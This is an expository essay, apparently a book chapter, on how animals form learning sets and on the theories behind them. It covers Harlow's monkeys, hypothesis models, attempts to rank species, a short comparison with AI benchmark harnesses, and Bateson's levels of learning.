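A record of training has a similar limitation. Epstein and colleagues knew exactly what they had taught their pigeons, but wrote that it was unclear why the birds pushed the box toward the banana. Birds that had learned to push the box toward the spot pushed it toward the banana only if they had also learned to peck the banana, so the banana had to matter to them first. This doesn't show whether a bird foresaw the box under the banana or responded to each new sight as it came. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, replicated the basic result but concluded that pigeons do not treat moving the box as a means to an end.

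To find out how an animal reaches a solution, experimenters have to change the problem so that different processes would lead to different behavior. The crows joined their pieces depending on where the food was, and the successful chimpanzees added water only when they needed it to get the peanut. An animal that merely repeated an act associated with food would have been less selective. Even so, von Bayern and colleagues still considered their crows' mental processes opaque. Similarly, Harlow's Trial 2 scores do not show whether a monkey was following a rule.

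## What a monkey learns when it forms a learning set

A monkey that usually chooses correctly on Trial 2 may be following the rule win-stay, lose-shift. But it would score just as well if it had merely lost habits that had interfered with its choices, or if it had come to expect food from objects more than from sides of the tray. Psychologists have defended each explanation. To decide between them, they studied the mistakes animals make before they master a problem and invented problems in which the usual rule gives the wrong answer.

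### Mistakes with a pattern

The study of these mistakes began with rats. The psychologist Karl Lashley, who had trained several hundred of them, had the impression that a rat learning to respond to a light usually tries other things first, such as going to one side or following the experimenter's movements. He thought the rat then learned about the light very quickly, and that its earlier practice had contributed nothing. But he knew of no objective way to record this.

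In 1932 Krechevsky tried to provide one in *Hypothesis versus chance in the pre-solution period in sensory discrimination-learning*, using records of rats that had learned a task with hurdles. He concluded that a rat's early behavior is orderly. The rat tries a solution, gives it up when it fails and tries another, until it finds the correct one. Krechevsky called these attempts "hypotheses", though he didn't need the term to imply reasoning. Smith's *The Docile Nature of "Hypotheses"*, an abstract of one of Krechevsky's later papers, defines a hypothesis as a systematic way of responding before the animal has solved the problem. In this sense, a rat that keeps turning left has a hypothesis regardless of what, if anything, it is thinking.

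Krechevsky (1933) also ran rats for 14 days on a problem that had no solution. The rats could follow any of eight hypotheses, each of which would lead to an open alley half the time and a dead end half the time. This is a good way to study hypotheses because if a rat still turns left day after day, it can't be because left turns have brought more success.

Kenneth Spence, the main critic of this view, argued from 1936 onward that an animal learns a little about everything it perceives, from the first trial. Suppose a rat starts with a strong tendency to go left and a weak tendency to approach the light. If only the light reliably leads to food, the tendency to approach it grows on every trial, but the rat keeps going left until the light's pull is stronger. The rat would seem to an observer to switch suddenly from one hypothesis to another, although it had been learning about the light all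 along. Orderly mistakes are therefore not enough to show that an animal tests hypotheses.

Harlow found in 1950 that his monkeys' mistakes were orderly too. Medin describes the four kinds that he distinguished:

| Error | What the monkey does | How it shows in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus perseveration | Keeps choosing the wrong object because it likes that object or avoids the other | Long runs of errors |
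| Differential cue | Finds food under the funnel on the left, and learns partly to go left | Extra errors when the correct object first changes sides |
| Position preference | Keeps choosing the same side | Choices that ignore where the correct object is |
| Response shift | Leaves the correct object to try the other one | Extra errors after a correct choice |

Harlow built a theory on these errors. He assumed that the correct response is available to the monkey from the beginning but competes with the tendencies in the table. The only learning process in the theory is inhibition, which weakens those tendencies. A monkey has formed a learning set when it has lost them, so it ends up with fewer habits than it started with.

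An experiment by Abordo and Rumbaugh fits this account. They gave squirrel monkeys problems in which the correct object changed sides after every correct choice, so returning to the same side never earned a reward. These monkeys later did better on ordinary problems than monkeys trained only on ordinary problems. But position preferences cause only a small share of monkeys' errors, so this result can't support much of the theory.

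The evidence on differential cue errors is less favorable. Harlow compared the errors monkeys made when the correct object first changed sides with their errors on comparable trials when it had not yet moved. He reported that the ratio fell toward 1, which would mean that this kind of error was disappearing. Davis, McDowell and Thorson found in 1953 that the number of errors fell but the ratio, if anything, rose. Errors can fall without the ratio changing. For example, if monkeys make 30 errors on the first kind of trial and 20 on the other early in training, and later make six and four, the ratio is 1.5 both times. These monkeys have improved on both kinds of trial, and there is no sign that losing this particular error made them better.

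Medin thought Harlow's theory was too undeveloped to test properly, because nobody could measure how much of a monkey's behavior each error factor controlled. Some errors also persist after training, as the object preferences of Bessemer's experienced monkeys showed. A more basic weakness is that the theory assumes the monkey has the correct response from the outset. If that response is win-stay, lose-shift, Harlow has explained why it took so long to appear, but not how the monkey acquired it.

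### Rewarding a rule

In Marvin Levine's 1959 model, reward strengthens whole hypotheses, and the correct response is one hypothesis among several. Choosing by side or by a favorite object brings a reward on about half the trials, while the correct hypothesis (win-stay, lose-shift) brings one on every trial after the first, so it gradually displaces the others.

Levine's theory improves on Harlow's by making it possible to estimate how often monkeys use each hypothesis. Suppose the funnel is on the left on Trial 1, on the right on Trial 2 and on the left again on Trial 3. A monkey that chooses left each time is going by position, and one that chooses the funnel each time is going by the object. Levine used the frequencies of some of these choice sequences to estimate the share of each hypothesis, then predicted how often other sequences would occur. Medin judged that the predictions generally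 agreed quite well with the data. Monkeys seemed to use only position preference, stimulus preference and the correct solution, and otherwise to behave randomly. This list does not include differential cue and response shift, two of Harlow's four errors.

Levine's model includes only one assumption about memory, that a hypothesis lasts for at least three trials. The model is therefore compatible with the monkeys' ability to remember particular answers for a day or longer, but can't explain it. Bowman proposed treating win-stay and lose-shift as separate hypotheses that monkeys may learn separately. This would help explain why monkeys that are good at ordinary problems still need practice with reversals, where they have to apply lose-shift to an object that has reliably led to a reward.

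Frank Restle published a more abstract theory in 1958. He divided the cues in a learning-set experiment into three classes. Type *a* cues, such as "the object that had food under it last time", are valid in every problem. They have to be abstract because the objects keep changing. Type *b* cues are valid only within one problem, such as the funnel while the food is under it. Type *c* cues, such as the left side, are never valid. In Restle's theory, a monkey forms a learning set by learning to use Type *a* cues and ignore the others.

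Restle put this into equations and found parameter values that made them closely match learning curves from earlier experiments, both within and across problems. This is weaker support than it may seem, because he could choose the values to fit the curves. The theory also makes a riskier prediction: if trained monkeys ignore Type *b* cues, the funnel's being correct this morning should not affect their choices when it comes back this afternoon.

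### Whether old answers stop mattering

Riopelle had proposed something similar in 1953 under the name "transfer suppression". He thought that monkeys learn to stop carrying old answers over to new problems, until they treat every problem as unrelated to the others. To test this, he gave untrained monkeys six problems a day for 63 days. The sixth problem each day reused the objects from the first or the fourth, with the correct object switched. A monkey that carried over the old answer would choose wrongly on the first trial, and a monkey that didn't would be wrong about half the time. According to Medin, the monkeys chose wrongly on 80% of these first trials at the start and 60% eventually. From Trial 2 onward they did as well on the reversed problems as on new ones.

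Riopelle's monkeys can't have formed their learning set through transfer suppression, even if that is what their results look like. Stollnitz and Schrier pointed out in 1968 that the monkeys had largely formed the set before they began to suppress old answers. Stollnitz and Schrier's own experienced monkeys, which were right on only 17% of such first trials, still carried over old answers about as much as Riopelle's beginners did. Stumptail monkeys that already had a learning set didn't improve on these trials even with longer practice, and stumptails again failed to improve over 13 weeks in a replication that Schrier published in 1969.

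The rhesus monkeys in the replication did improve, and one ended up significantly above chance. This is even stronger evidence against suppression, because a monkey that ignores the earlier problem should score only 50%. To do better, it has to remember the old answer and choose the opposite. Medin concludes that these monkeys had learned to reverse their choice when familiar objects came back. This is plausible because Riopelle and Copeland had already shown that monkeys can learn to do this at an arbitrary signal.

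Restle's theory is wrong about Type *b* cues, because monkeys with a good learning set continue to use them. The theory could still be right that the monkeys also learn an abstract cue, since these experiments don't rule out that a monkey follows the last result in a new problem and its memory in an old one.

### What reward does

The main alternative to the hypothesis account was the theory of Clark Hull and Spence, in which reward directly strengthens an animal's tendency to repeat the choice it has just made, and the absence of reward weakens it. In 1964 Hayne Reese modified this theory to cover learning sets. His version correctly predicts that early in training, monkeys make fewer mistakes in the rest of a problem if their first choice was right, while late in training they make fewer if it was wrong.

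Other predictions of Reese's version fit the evidence less well. According to Medin, it implies that monkeys must overcome their preferences for particular objects before they can become efficient, and that they should remember answers less well as training goes on. But Bessemer's monkeys were efficient even though they kept their preferences, and experienced monkeys remember answers well.

A more serious difficulty comes from two-trial problems in which monkeys have to do the opposite of what reward should make them do. In a win-shift problem, the monkey always finds food on Trial 1, and on Trial 2 the food is under the object it didn't choose. In a lose-stay problem, it finds nothing on Trial 1 and must choose the same object again. If reward automatically strengthened the choice it followed, Trial 1 of each win-shift problem would strengthen the wrong choice. Yet in a long series of experiments,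 mostly by McDowell, Brown and Gaylord, monkeys learned both kinds of problem.

They also learned lose-shift and, usually, win-stay. Win-stay was by far the hardest of the four, and in a few experiments the monkeys didn't learn it at all. This is strange for any theory in which reward strengthens responses, since win-stay only requires repeating what has just worked. Medin had no clear explanation, but suggested that a liking for novelty might be involved, or the overall frequency of reward, because each group usually got only one kind of problem. The frequency of reward on Trial 1 can't explain why win-stay was harder than win-shift, though, since both groups found food on every first trial. Curiosity about the untried object is a better candidate. The result is also awkward for hypothesis theories, which allow monkeys to learn win-shift but don't explain why it should be easier than win-stay.

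Riopelle and his colleagues showed in 1954 and 1955 that the signal on Trial 1 doesn't have to be food. In their six-trial problems, the monkey might find food, a marble or nothing under the first object it chose. Depending on the group, this result signaled that food would be under either the same object or the other one on Trials 2 to 6. Monkeys that had to keep choosing the same object after finding a marble did at least as well as those that had to do so after finding food. Medin suggests that food may be a slightly worse signal because it distracts the monkey from the object.

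A defender of Hull and Spence could reasonably reply that the marble had become rewarding in itself because food regularly followed it. The marble experiments are therefore less decisive than the win-shift ones, where the monkey receives real food on Trial 1 and still learns to go elsewhere.

An unpublished study by Schrier and Harlow suggests that the effect of a reward depends on a monkey's earlier experience with rewards. When experimenters present a single object on Trial 1, as Bessemer did, monkeys usually do about 10 percentage points better after finding nothing than after finding food. Schrier and Harlow put the single object over the center well, which they had otherwise used only to give monkeys practice at moving objects, and the gap was five times as large. The monkeys seem to have learned almost nothing from the food. Medin suspects that the earlier practice had taught them not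 to attend to a single rewarded object.

Reward can thus be a source of information, as the hypothesis theories assume. But monkeys infer less from it than someone who understood the problem would. If the funnel is empty, the food must be under the cube. In 1963 Lockhart, Parks and Davenport tested whether experienced pigtail monkeys know this by replacing one of the two objects after Trial 1. When they replaced the object the monkey had not chosen, the monkey chose correctly 85% of the time on Trial 2. When they replaced the one it had chosen, so that it had to judge the other by elimination, it performed at chance. These monkeys had learned whether the object they chose was good or bad, and apparently nothing about the other one.

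Monkeys can go beyond this with enough practice. Bowman and Takemura found in 1966 that monkeys slowly learned to pick the object they had not chosen before when it reappeared as the correct one, though they may have learned only to pick whichever object was familiar. Still, the ordinary learning set seems narrower than an understanding that exactly one of the two objects has food under it.

### Learning what to expect

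Medin's own theory uses no abstract rules. He took it from a model by William Estes, in which an animal looks over the available cues, anticipates how much reward each would bring and responds to the most promising one. Medin calls this anticipated reward "feedback". In an ordinary problem the monkey has four cues, the two objects and the two sides. When it responds to a cue, the result raises or lowers the reward it expects from that cue.

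Improvement across problems comes from generalization, the tendency to treat similar things alike. A monkey that has often found food under objects strongly expects to find it under new objects that resemble them. This can't help it choose correctly on Trial 1, because the expectation rises for both the right object and the wrong one, but it makes the monkey attend to objects.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inexperienced monkey expects a reward of 0.5 from either side of the tray, 0.3 from the funnel and 0.1 from the cube. It has learned that the funnel is better than the cube, but it will choose by side because it expects more from either side than from either object. Now suppose that an experienced monkey expects 0.9 from the funnel, 0.8 from the cube and 0.5 from either side. The difference between the objects is smaller, but this monkey will choose the funnel. The result of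 one trial can be enough to create such a difference, so the experienced monkey can solve the problem by Trial 2.

Medin's computer simulation of this process produced typical learning curves within and across problems. It also reproduced the shift from learning more after a correct first choice to learning more after an error, and a pattern of errors like that of real monkeys. The theory does not require monkeys to discard what they learned about particular objects, so it is compatible with their good memory for old answers.

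These successes show that a learner without an abstract rule could behave much like Harlow's monkeys, but not that the monkeys worked this way, and Medin left criticism of the theory to future tests. Win-shift is a difficulty for this theory too. Medin says that reward can lower what a monkey expects from an object if training has taught it that nonreward follows reward. But the objects are new in every problem, so the monkey must have learned a general relation between one result and the next, which is quite close to the abstract rule the theory was meant to avoid.

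Medin suggested that the monkey learns "what to expect", and he contrasted this with learning how to learn. The contrast is a little misleading, because his monkey does learn to learn, as defined at the start. It stays at chance on Trial 1 but gets better on Trial 2 because earlier problems have changed how it uses new results. Medin disputes only that the monkey needs a concept to do this.

### How fast an ideal learner would be

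A small Bayesian model, of a kind that researchers also use for transformers, can show how much evidence the monkeys had. It is an illustration only, and none of these psychologists proposed it. A Bayesian learner has a degree of belief in each of several hypotheses and revises it according to how well each one predicted what happened:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under one hypothesis ÷ its probability under the other)

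Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses. Under the object rule, the food stays with the same object for the whole problem, while under pure chance, either object may hide the food on any trial. The learner believes in the object rule to degree *w*. In each problem it acts on that rule with probability *w* and otherwise guesses, so its Trial 2 accuracy is 0.5 + *w*/2. This is the earlier estimate with *w* in place of *p*, so *w* rises from 0.04 to 0.80 for Harlow's monkeys, but these values are now degrees of belief.

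Trial 1 of a six-trial problem does not favor either hypothesis. On each of the next five trials, the food's location has a probability of 1 under the object rule and ½ under chance. The probability of all five locations under chance is (½)⁵, or 1/32, so one problem favors the object rule by 32 to 1.

| Problems completed | Odds on the object rule | *w* | Trial 2 accuracy on the next problem |
|---|---|---|---|
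| 0 | 1 to 24 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 1 | 1.33 to 1 | 0.57 | 79% |
| 2 | 43 to 1 | 0.98 | 99% |

The learner is nearly perfect after two problems, and it would not take much longer if it had started out far more skeptical. With initial odds of one in a million, the object rule would be about 50% likely after four problems and 97% likely after five. The learner would have learned the rule in even fewer problems on Harlow's first ones, which had 50 trials each.

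Harlow's monkeys took hundreds of problems. For *w* to rise from 0.04 to 0.80, the odds have to rise by a factor of 96. If this happened evenly over the 232 problems before the last block, the odds rose by about 2% per problem, whereas the ideal learner multiplies them by 32. Low initial confidence in the rule therefore poorly explains why the monkeys were so slow. Either they used very little of the evidence in each problem, or they couldn't yet consider the object rule and training had to build it.

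The model makes the learner's task easier by including only one rival hypothesis, but adding "the food is always on the left" would make little difference, because the food soon turns up on the right. The assumption that the learner sometimes guesses matters more. If the food were placed by chance, guessing would be no better than following the object rule, so a learner that always took the best option would follow the rule from the first problem, however weakly it believed the rule. The beginners' 52% can represent a weak belief only if monkeys don't always take the best option.

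In the most telling case, Riopelle's monkeys had 2,000 trials on six pairs of objects, yet did about as well on new problems as untrained monkeys. An ideal learner would have been practically certain of the object rule long before the end, but these monkeys seem to have used the evidence only to learn six answers. The result is also a problem for Medin, since few monkeys can have had better reason to expect food from objects. He would have to say that six pairs were too few for the expectation to spread to objects that looked different. Levine would have to explain why a hypothesis that led to food on every trial after the first didn't grow strong in 2,000 trials. The most likely answer is that remembering the six correct objects worked just as well.

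## Ranking species by how fast they form learning sets

How fast Riopelle's monkeys formed a learning set depended heavily on which problems he gave them. In the 1960s some comparative psychologists nevertheless hoped to use this speed to rank species by intelligence.

The older way to rank species was to measure how quickly an animal masters a single task. Psych Web's *Laws of Learning* reports that Thorndike found species differed in how fast they learned and where they levelled off, although all their learning curves had the same S shape. This suggests that species share one learning process that runs at different speeds, so they could be ranked by speed. But speed on a single task may not reflect learning ability, since a cat may open a box sooner than a monkey only because its paw fits the latch.

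Measuring improvement across problems seemed to avoid this difficulty. An animal's performance on late problems is compared with its own performance on early ones, so a handicap that stays the same throughout should cancel out. Every species is also scored on the same scale, the percentage correct on Trial 2, where guessing gives 50% and perfect use of the first trial's result gives 100%. Learning how to solve a class of problems also seems closer to what people mean by intelligence than learning to pull a loop.

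### Warren's graph

In 1965 the psychologist J. M. Warren published a graph of Trial 2 accuracy for six species, which Thomas reproduces. The graph extends to 1,800 problems. Rhesus monkeys improved fastest, followed by squirrel monkeys, marmosets and cats, while rats and squirrels stayed closest to chance. William Hodos extended the comparison to 16 species in 1970, with rats, squirrels and tree shrews near the bottom.

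The ranking also seemed to match measurements of the animals' brains. Thomas reports that in 1977 Riddell and Corl correlated the slopes of 13 species' learning-set curves with three brain indices and found correlations of 0.87, 0.95 and 0.98. The highest was for an index that estimates how many neurons an animal has beyond those it needs for its vital functions. These were Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the species on each measure, so 0.98 means that the two orders differ by at most about four swaps between neighboring species. Riddell and Corl concluded that brain indices are reliably related to learning ability, but they based this on four other learning tasks as well.

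The weak point is the assumption that a constant handicap cancels out. Suppose that an animal uses the result of Trial 1 on a share *p* of its problems, but registers the difference between the two objects on only a share *q* of them. If it guesses otherwise,

Trial 2 accuracy = ½ + ½*pq*

An animal with a perfect learning set (*p* = 1) that registers the difference only 30% of the time will score 65%. It has learned everything it needs to know about this class of problem, but its score has risen only 15 points from the chance level of 50%. Comparing the animal's score with its own starting score doesn't remove the handicap, because the handicap also shrinks the improvement.

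Warren came to a similar view of his own graph. When he reprinted Hodos's version in 1974, he concluded that the differences probably had more to do with the animals' sensitivity to visual cues than with learning.

By then the ranking had become less clear. In a 1967 comparison of mink, ferrets, skunks and cats, Doty, Jones and Doty found that the mink and ferrets did better than the cats and about as well as some monkeys. If ability rose steadily from rodents through carnivores to primates, mink and ferrets should have performed about as well as cats. The strongest evidence against the ranking came from an animal at the bottom of the graph.

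### Rats that smell the answer

In *Visual and olfactory oddity learning in rats*, Thomas and Noble (1988) tested four rats with plastic and wooden objects, then three others with ping-pong balls scented with food flavorings such as almond and rum, in nearly the same apparatus. The same item stayed correct throughout each oddity problem, so a rat could learn the problem as an ordinary discrimination. The table shows the median number of trials the rats needed to master each of the first five problems.

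| Problem | Objects | Odors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 110 | 60 |
| 3 | 180 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 110 | 20 |

The rats with objects did not get steadily faster over the next five problems either. The rats with odors then did 300 new five-trial problems and averaged 67% correct on Trial 2, compared with 45% on Trial 1. They reached their final level early in the series.

The groups were tiny, and ten problems is a short series by Harlow's standards. Still, it is hard to see how a single number for "the rat" could describe both columns. The results also refine Warren's explanation. The rats with objects eventually made 18 correct choices out of 20 on each of their ten problems, so they could tell the objects apart, but they were slow every time to connect an object with food. A species can therefore be at a disadvantage with visual problems even if its eyesight is good enough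 for them.

Bailey and Thomas (1998), in *An Investigation of Oddity Concept Learning by Rats*, got higher scores with longer training. Trial 2 accuracy for the four rats reported rose from 60% on the first 15 problems to the 87% mentioned earlier on the next 15, then fell to 82% and 75%. Bailey and Thomas note that many readers will find this unusually fast compared with other species, including primates, on visual problems.

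The comparison makes the rats look somewhat better than they were. Each problem lasted 40 to 100 trials, so the rats had completed at least 600 trials before they began problem 16. Warren's graph shows the number of problems but not the number of trials. Bailey and Thomas also repeated a trial after an error, up to five times, until the rat chose correctly. A rat that guessed wrong on Trial 1 had therefore usually found the food under the right ball before Trial 2, whereas a monkey that guessed wrong in Harlow's procedure had seen only that there was no food under the wrong object. Lockhart, Parks and Davenport found that even experienced monkeys may not infer from this that the food is under the other object.

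In 1972 Langworthy and Jennings had reported an even higher score, 93% on Trial 2 by problem 29, but they apparently put food only under the correct ball. Thomas and Noble point out that the rats might have smelled it. They calculate that these rats were also right on 69% of the first trials of the last five problems, which could be because they smelled the food or because they had grasped the concept of oddity. Both later experiments also had food under the wrong choices, but rats could reach food only by choosing correctly.

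Critics have also questioned whether rats form learning sets at all. Reid (1992) trained rats on a series of odor problems and concluded in *The Neurobiology of Olfactory Learning in the Rat* that they probably don't learn the complex abstract rules that primates were thought to learn. The rats might just have lost habits that interfered, which is close to Harlow's account of his monkeys.

Slotnick, Hanford and Hodos (2000), in *Can Rats Acquire an Olfactory Learning Set?*, tested this. They gave some rats many two-odor problems and gave control rats repeated sessions on a single problem. The control rats became nearly perfect on that problem, so they must have lost most of their disruptive habits. But they began at chance when given two new odors. The rats with varied training came close to solving new problems without errors. Riopelle's study with six pairs of objects was similar and had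 the same outcome.

This is strong evidence that the variety of problems mattered. It does not prove that the rats followed an abstract rule. The monkeys' scores do not prove that either, because Medin's simulation reproduced them without such a rule. It would be unfair to rank monkeys above rats by requiring that proof only from the rats.

The rats also remembered old answers much as the monkeys did. In four consecutive problems in Bailey and Thomas's series, the wrong odor happened to have been correct in a problem at least eight days earlier. All four rats chose that odor on the first trial of each problem.

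These results matter because one misplaced species can greatly change the correlations between learning and brain indices. If 13 species ranked identically on both measures, and a change of materials moved one of them from twelfth to second in learning, the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.70. Thomas thinks the rat experiments raise serious questions about Riddell and Corl's result, but nobody can calculate a corrected figure until researchers have tested the other species with the materials that suit them best.

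### The ladder and the null hypothesis

A ranking of living species does not show the stages by which intelligence evolved, even if the measure is perfect and the ranking correlates well with brain size. Some readers took Warren's order to show these stages, an idea that Hodos and the neuroscientist C. B. G. Campbell had already attacked in *Scala Naturae* (1969), whose title refers to the ancient notion of a ladder of living things. Rats are not the ancestors of cats, nor cats of monkeys. Their lines separated long ago and have all been changing ever since.

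Their objection still allows species to be ranked, just as one can rank animals by running speed without claiming that fast ones evolved from slow ones. Someone who wants only to know whether rhesus monkeys learn better than rats can accept everything Hodos and Campbell say about evolution, but still has to account for rats' reliance on smell.

Euan Macphail drew a more radical conclusion in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982). He proposed that psychologists should accept, until someone refutes it, the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. Reported differences could have come from what the animals perceive, how they move or how much they want the reward. The rat results fit this explanation, since an apparent difference in learning shrank when the experimenters changed the materials.

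Macphail's position is hard to refute because a defender can always suggest one more factor that the experimenters didn't equalize. In the 1960s, M. E. Bitterman had recommended limiting this problem by varying the suspected factor systematically. If rats and monkeys differ at every level of hunger, hunger doesn't explain the difference. This works for one factor at a time, but there are many factors and they may interact. Failure to exclude them all also isn't evidence that two species are equal. Macphail's hypothesis is useful as a standard that claims of a difference should meet, but it doesn't describe well what researchers know about animals.

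### Attempts to repair the measure

The psychologist Duane Rumbaugh tried to make the test itself fairer. In his transfer index, an experimenter trains every animal on a problem until it reaches the same accuracy, usually 67% or 84%, and then switches which object is correct. The index is

accuracy after the switch ÷ accuracy before it

An animal that scores 84% correct before the switch and 63% after it has an index of 0.75. Slow learners get as many trials as they need before the switch, so a slow start should not lower their index. Rumbaugh, Bell and Gill's *Two discrimination test apparatuses for primates* describes a fully automated system built to measure the index and so compare the learning-set abilities of different primate genera fairly.

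The index has also been used to study the effect of extra training. Rumbaugh, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (2010) report in *The Foundations of Primate Intelligence and Language Skills* that even slightly more training before the switch substantially helps apes and other large primates but harms small ones. They think small primates mainly strengthen an association with the first object, which then interferes after the switch, while larger-brained species can learn a relation that makes the switch easier. This result is harder to attribute to the apparatus than a difference in learning speed is. Poor eyesight would slow an animal's learning, but there is no obvious reason it would make extra training harmful.

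However, species trained to the same accuracy can differ in how much experience they have had. A species that needs 200 trials to reach 84% has collected far more rewards from the first object than one that needs 40, so it may have a stronger habit to overcome. To score well on the index, an animal must also stop making a choice that was just being rewarded, which may depend on self-control as much as on learning. And because the usual problems are visual, the index is of little use for comparing monkeys with rats.

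An animal's other experience might matter as well. Johnson, French and colleagues measured the index in 13 capuchin monkeys before and after teaching them to steer a cursor with a joystick. The scores were higher afterwards, but not significantly. A modest effect could easily go undetected with 13 animals, so the result doesn't settle how much the index depends on a monkey's earlier laboratory experience.

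In 1980 Thomas argued that valid comparisons of intelligence based on quantitative differences, such as learning speed, may be impossible, and proposed comparing species on a hierarchy of qualitatively different kinds of learning instead. On this view, a species that meets the criterion on a task has the ability that task tests, no matter how many trials it took.

This makes success much easier to interpret. The rats' results with odors show that rats can form learning sets, and their failures with objects don't count against that. But when a species fails under every condition tried so far, it may be because experimenters haven't found conditions that suit it. The proposal also ignores how quickly each species learns, which people often want to know. If one animal needs 20 problems and another needs 2,000, under conditions that suit both, it seems odd to say that they have the ability equally.

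Another approach is to pool many kinds of test, in the hope that their peculiarities will average out. *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others* (2006), a meta-analysis of primate studies, notes that few researchers still thought it worth looking for differences in overall intelligence. It nevertheless found that some primates, especially the great apes, tended to do better across different tests. This counts against the strict form of Macphail's hypothesis. But averaging removes only the peculiarities that differ from test to test, and most of the tests could favour animals with good eyes and skilful hands.

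These criticisms don't apply to comparisons between learners that differ in one respect but share their senses, motivation and apparatus. Slotnick and colleagues compared groups of rats, so neither the smell of the materials nor the appeal of the reward can explain why only one group did well on new problems. Comparisons between closely related species can sometimes come close to this standard, but comparisons between rats and rhesus monkeys can't, and there may be no apparatus that is equally natural for both.

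### Machines and their test harnesses

The idea of measuring intelligence by how efficiently something learns has returned in computer science. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking account of what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalize from that experience. In a simplified form, leaving out several weights,

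credit for a task = difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet's definition accounts for the advantages a species already has, which Warren's graph left out. A primate's brain is well suited to recognizing objects, and the formula would count that advantage on a visual problem in the denominator. Unfortunately, Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs for certain jobs, which nobody can calculate in general. In practice, a tester has to choose tasks that require little prior knowledge and hope that the systems being compared are otherwise alike.

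Chollet's approach led to the ARC-AGI tests. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. A language model needs a harness to play, which is software that shows it the game and passes its moves back. Suppose a model scores 60% with a standard harness and 95% with one that its developer designed to manage the model's context.

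This would partly be the rat problem again. The model has the same weights both times, so the lower score can't simply measure what those weights make possible. Giving every model the same harness also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, just as giving every species the same wooden objects didn't. By Thomas's standard, the higher score would show that the games are within the model's reach, as long as the harness didn't help with the games themselves.

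But a harness that manages the context does more than an experimental apparatus. The scented balls changed what the rats had to learn about but did not change their memories. Context management affects which earlier moves and results the model can still see when it chooses, and this record is the *h* in choice = *f*(θ, *h*). If the harness selects what to keep, it performs part of the memory's function, and the 95% is a joint result of the model and the harness. One could reply that the standard harness also selects what to keep, only in a way that suits this model less well, so the 60% is just as much a joint result.

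Scores with the standard harness are a reasonable way to compare how models do under common conditions, but the gap between two models' scores is not a reliable measure of the difference in their ability to learn. To find out how much of the gap comes from the harness, testers would have to run each model with both the standard harness and one designed for that model, much as Thomas and Noble tested rats with both objects and odors.

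## Bateson's levels of learning

Gregory Bateson also ranked creatures by the kinds of learning they can do, though only in passing. He guessed that flatworms stop at what he called Learning I and mammals other than humans at Learning II, while people occasionally reach Learning III. He was mainly interested in how people come to see themselves as free or fated, dominant or dependent, which he thought happened through learning to learn.

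### Deutero-learning

*Gregory Bateson on Deutero-Learning and Double Bind* (Visser, 2003) traces the idea to a conversation in which Lawrence Frank told Bateson that laboratory animals become "test-wise", meaning that after a series of experiments they learn new tasks faster than newcomers do. Bateson used this in a 1942 comment on a paper by his wife, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who had warned that using social science to engineer a planned society would undermine democracy.

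Bateson coined the term "proto-learning" for the ordinary learning that happens within one experiment. The slope of the learning curve shows its rate. When the same subject goes through a series of similar experiments, each curve tends to rise more steeply than the last, and Bateson coined "deutero-learning" for this change in the rate. It can be plotted as the percentage of correct responses after a fixed number of trials in each experiment. In Bateson's made-up example, which Thomas reproduces, the subject is 55% correct after ten trials of the first experiment, 70% in the second and 80% in the third. Harlow plotted his graph over successive problems in the same way, but used accuracy on the second trial.

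Bateson doubted that anyone could do such experiments. He accepted that people get better at memorizing lists of nonsense syllables, which the psychologist Clark Hull had measured carefully. But beyond rote learning he could not say what made two experiments "similar". He suggested calling them similar whenever experience with one speeds up learning in the other. This definition can be used to sort experiments, but it can't explain the faster learning, because it defines similarity by that effect. He left the sorting to experimenters and warned that their work was "likely to prove almost impossible", since even simple learning was hard to study with precision. Harlow didn't need a general definition because he used problems that were plainly alike.

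The two men seem to have started independently. Bateson's comment appeared in the proceedings of a conference on science, philosophy and religion, where few psychologists would have looked, and Harlow had submitted his first paper to a journal by June of the same year. Bateson later cited Harlow's 1949 paper in his work on schizophrenia. Thomas counts four references to Harlow in Bateson's 1972 collected essays and lists none to Bateson by Harlow. He thinks psychologists have celebrated Harlow and overlooked Bateson, who arguably saw the intricacies of learning to learn first. That may be true of the theory, but Bateson had no experiments of his own.

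### From Learning 0 to Learning IV

Bateson renamed his two kinds of learning and added others in "The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication", an essay he wrote in 1964 and extended in 1971. He modelled the scheme on Bertrand Russell's theory of logical types, which separates a class from its members. Each level of learning is a change in the level below it.

| Level | What changes | Bateson's examples |
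|---|---|---|
| Learning 0 | Nothing. The response is specific and, right or wrong, not open to correction | Taking a factory whistle to mean noon; an electronic circuit with its connections soldered in |
| Learning I | The specific response, as the learner corrects errors of choice within one set of alternatives | A dog coming to salivate at a buzzer; an animal ceasing to respond to a repeated disturbance |
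| Learning II | The process of Learning I, for instance through a corrected set of alternatives or a different way of punctuating experience | People memorizing each new list of syllables faster; animals needing fewer trials with each reversal |
| Learning III | The process of Learning II, for instance through a correction in the system of sets of alternatives | Learning to change the habits that Learning II produced; learning to form such habits more readily |
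| Learning IV | The process of Learning III | Probably none in any adult organism on Earth, though evolution and individual development together achieve it |

Behavior at Learning 0 can be very sophisticated. Bateson's extreme case is the imaginary player in John von Neumann's theory of games, who always works out the best move from the available information. This player may explore to gain information, or choose at random so that an opponent can't find a pattern. It can lose, but it learns nothing from losing, because with the same information it would rightly make the same move again. The levels therefore depend on which errors a learner can correct, not on how complex or clever its behavior is.

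Two kinds of error separate Learning I from Learning II. A learner may choose wrongly from the right set of alternatives, or it may choose from the wrong set. For example, if one of Harlow's monkeys takes the cube when the food is under the funnel, it has made the first kind of error. A monkey deciding between left and right has made the second, since no choice of side will solve the problem. Bateson adds that sets can overlap, so a learner may be right for the wrong reason, and its success then strengthens the mistake. Harlow's differential cue errors arise in this way.

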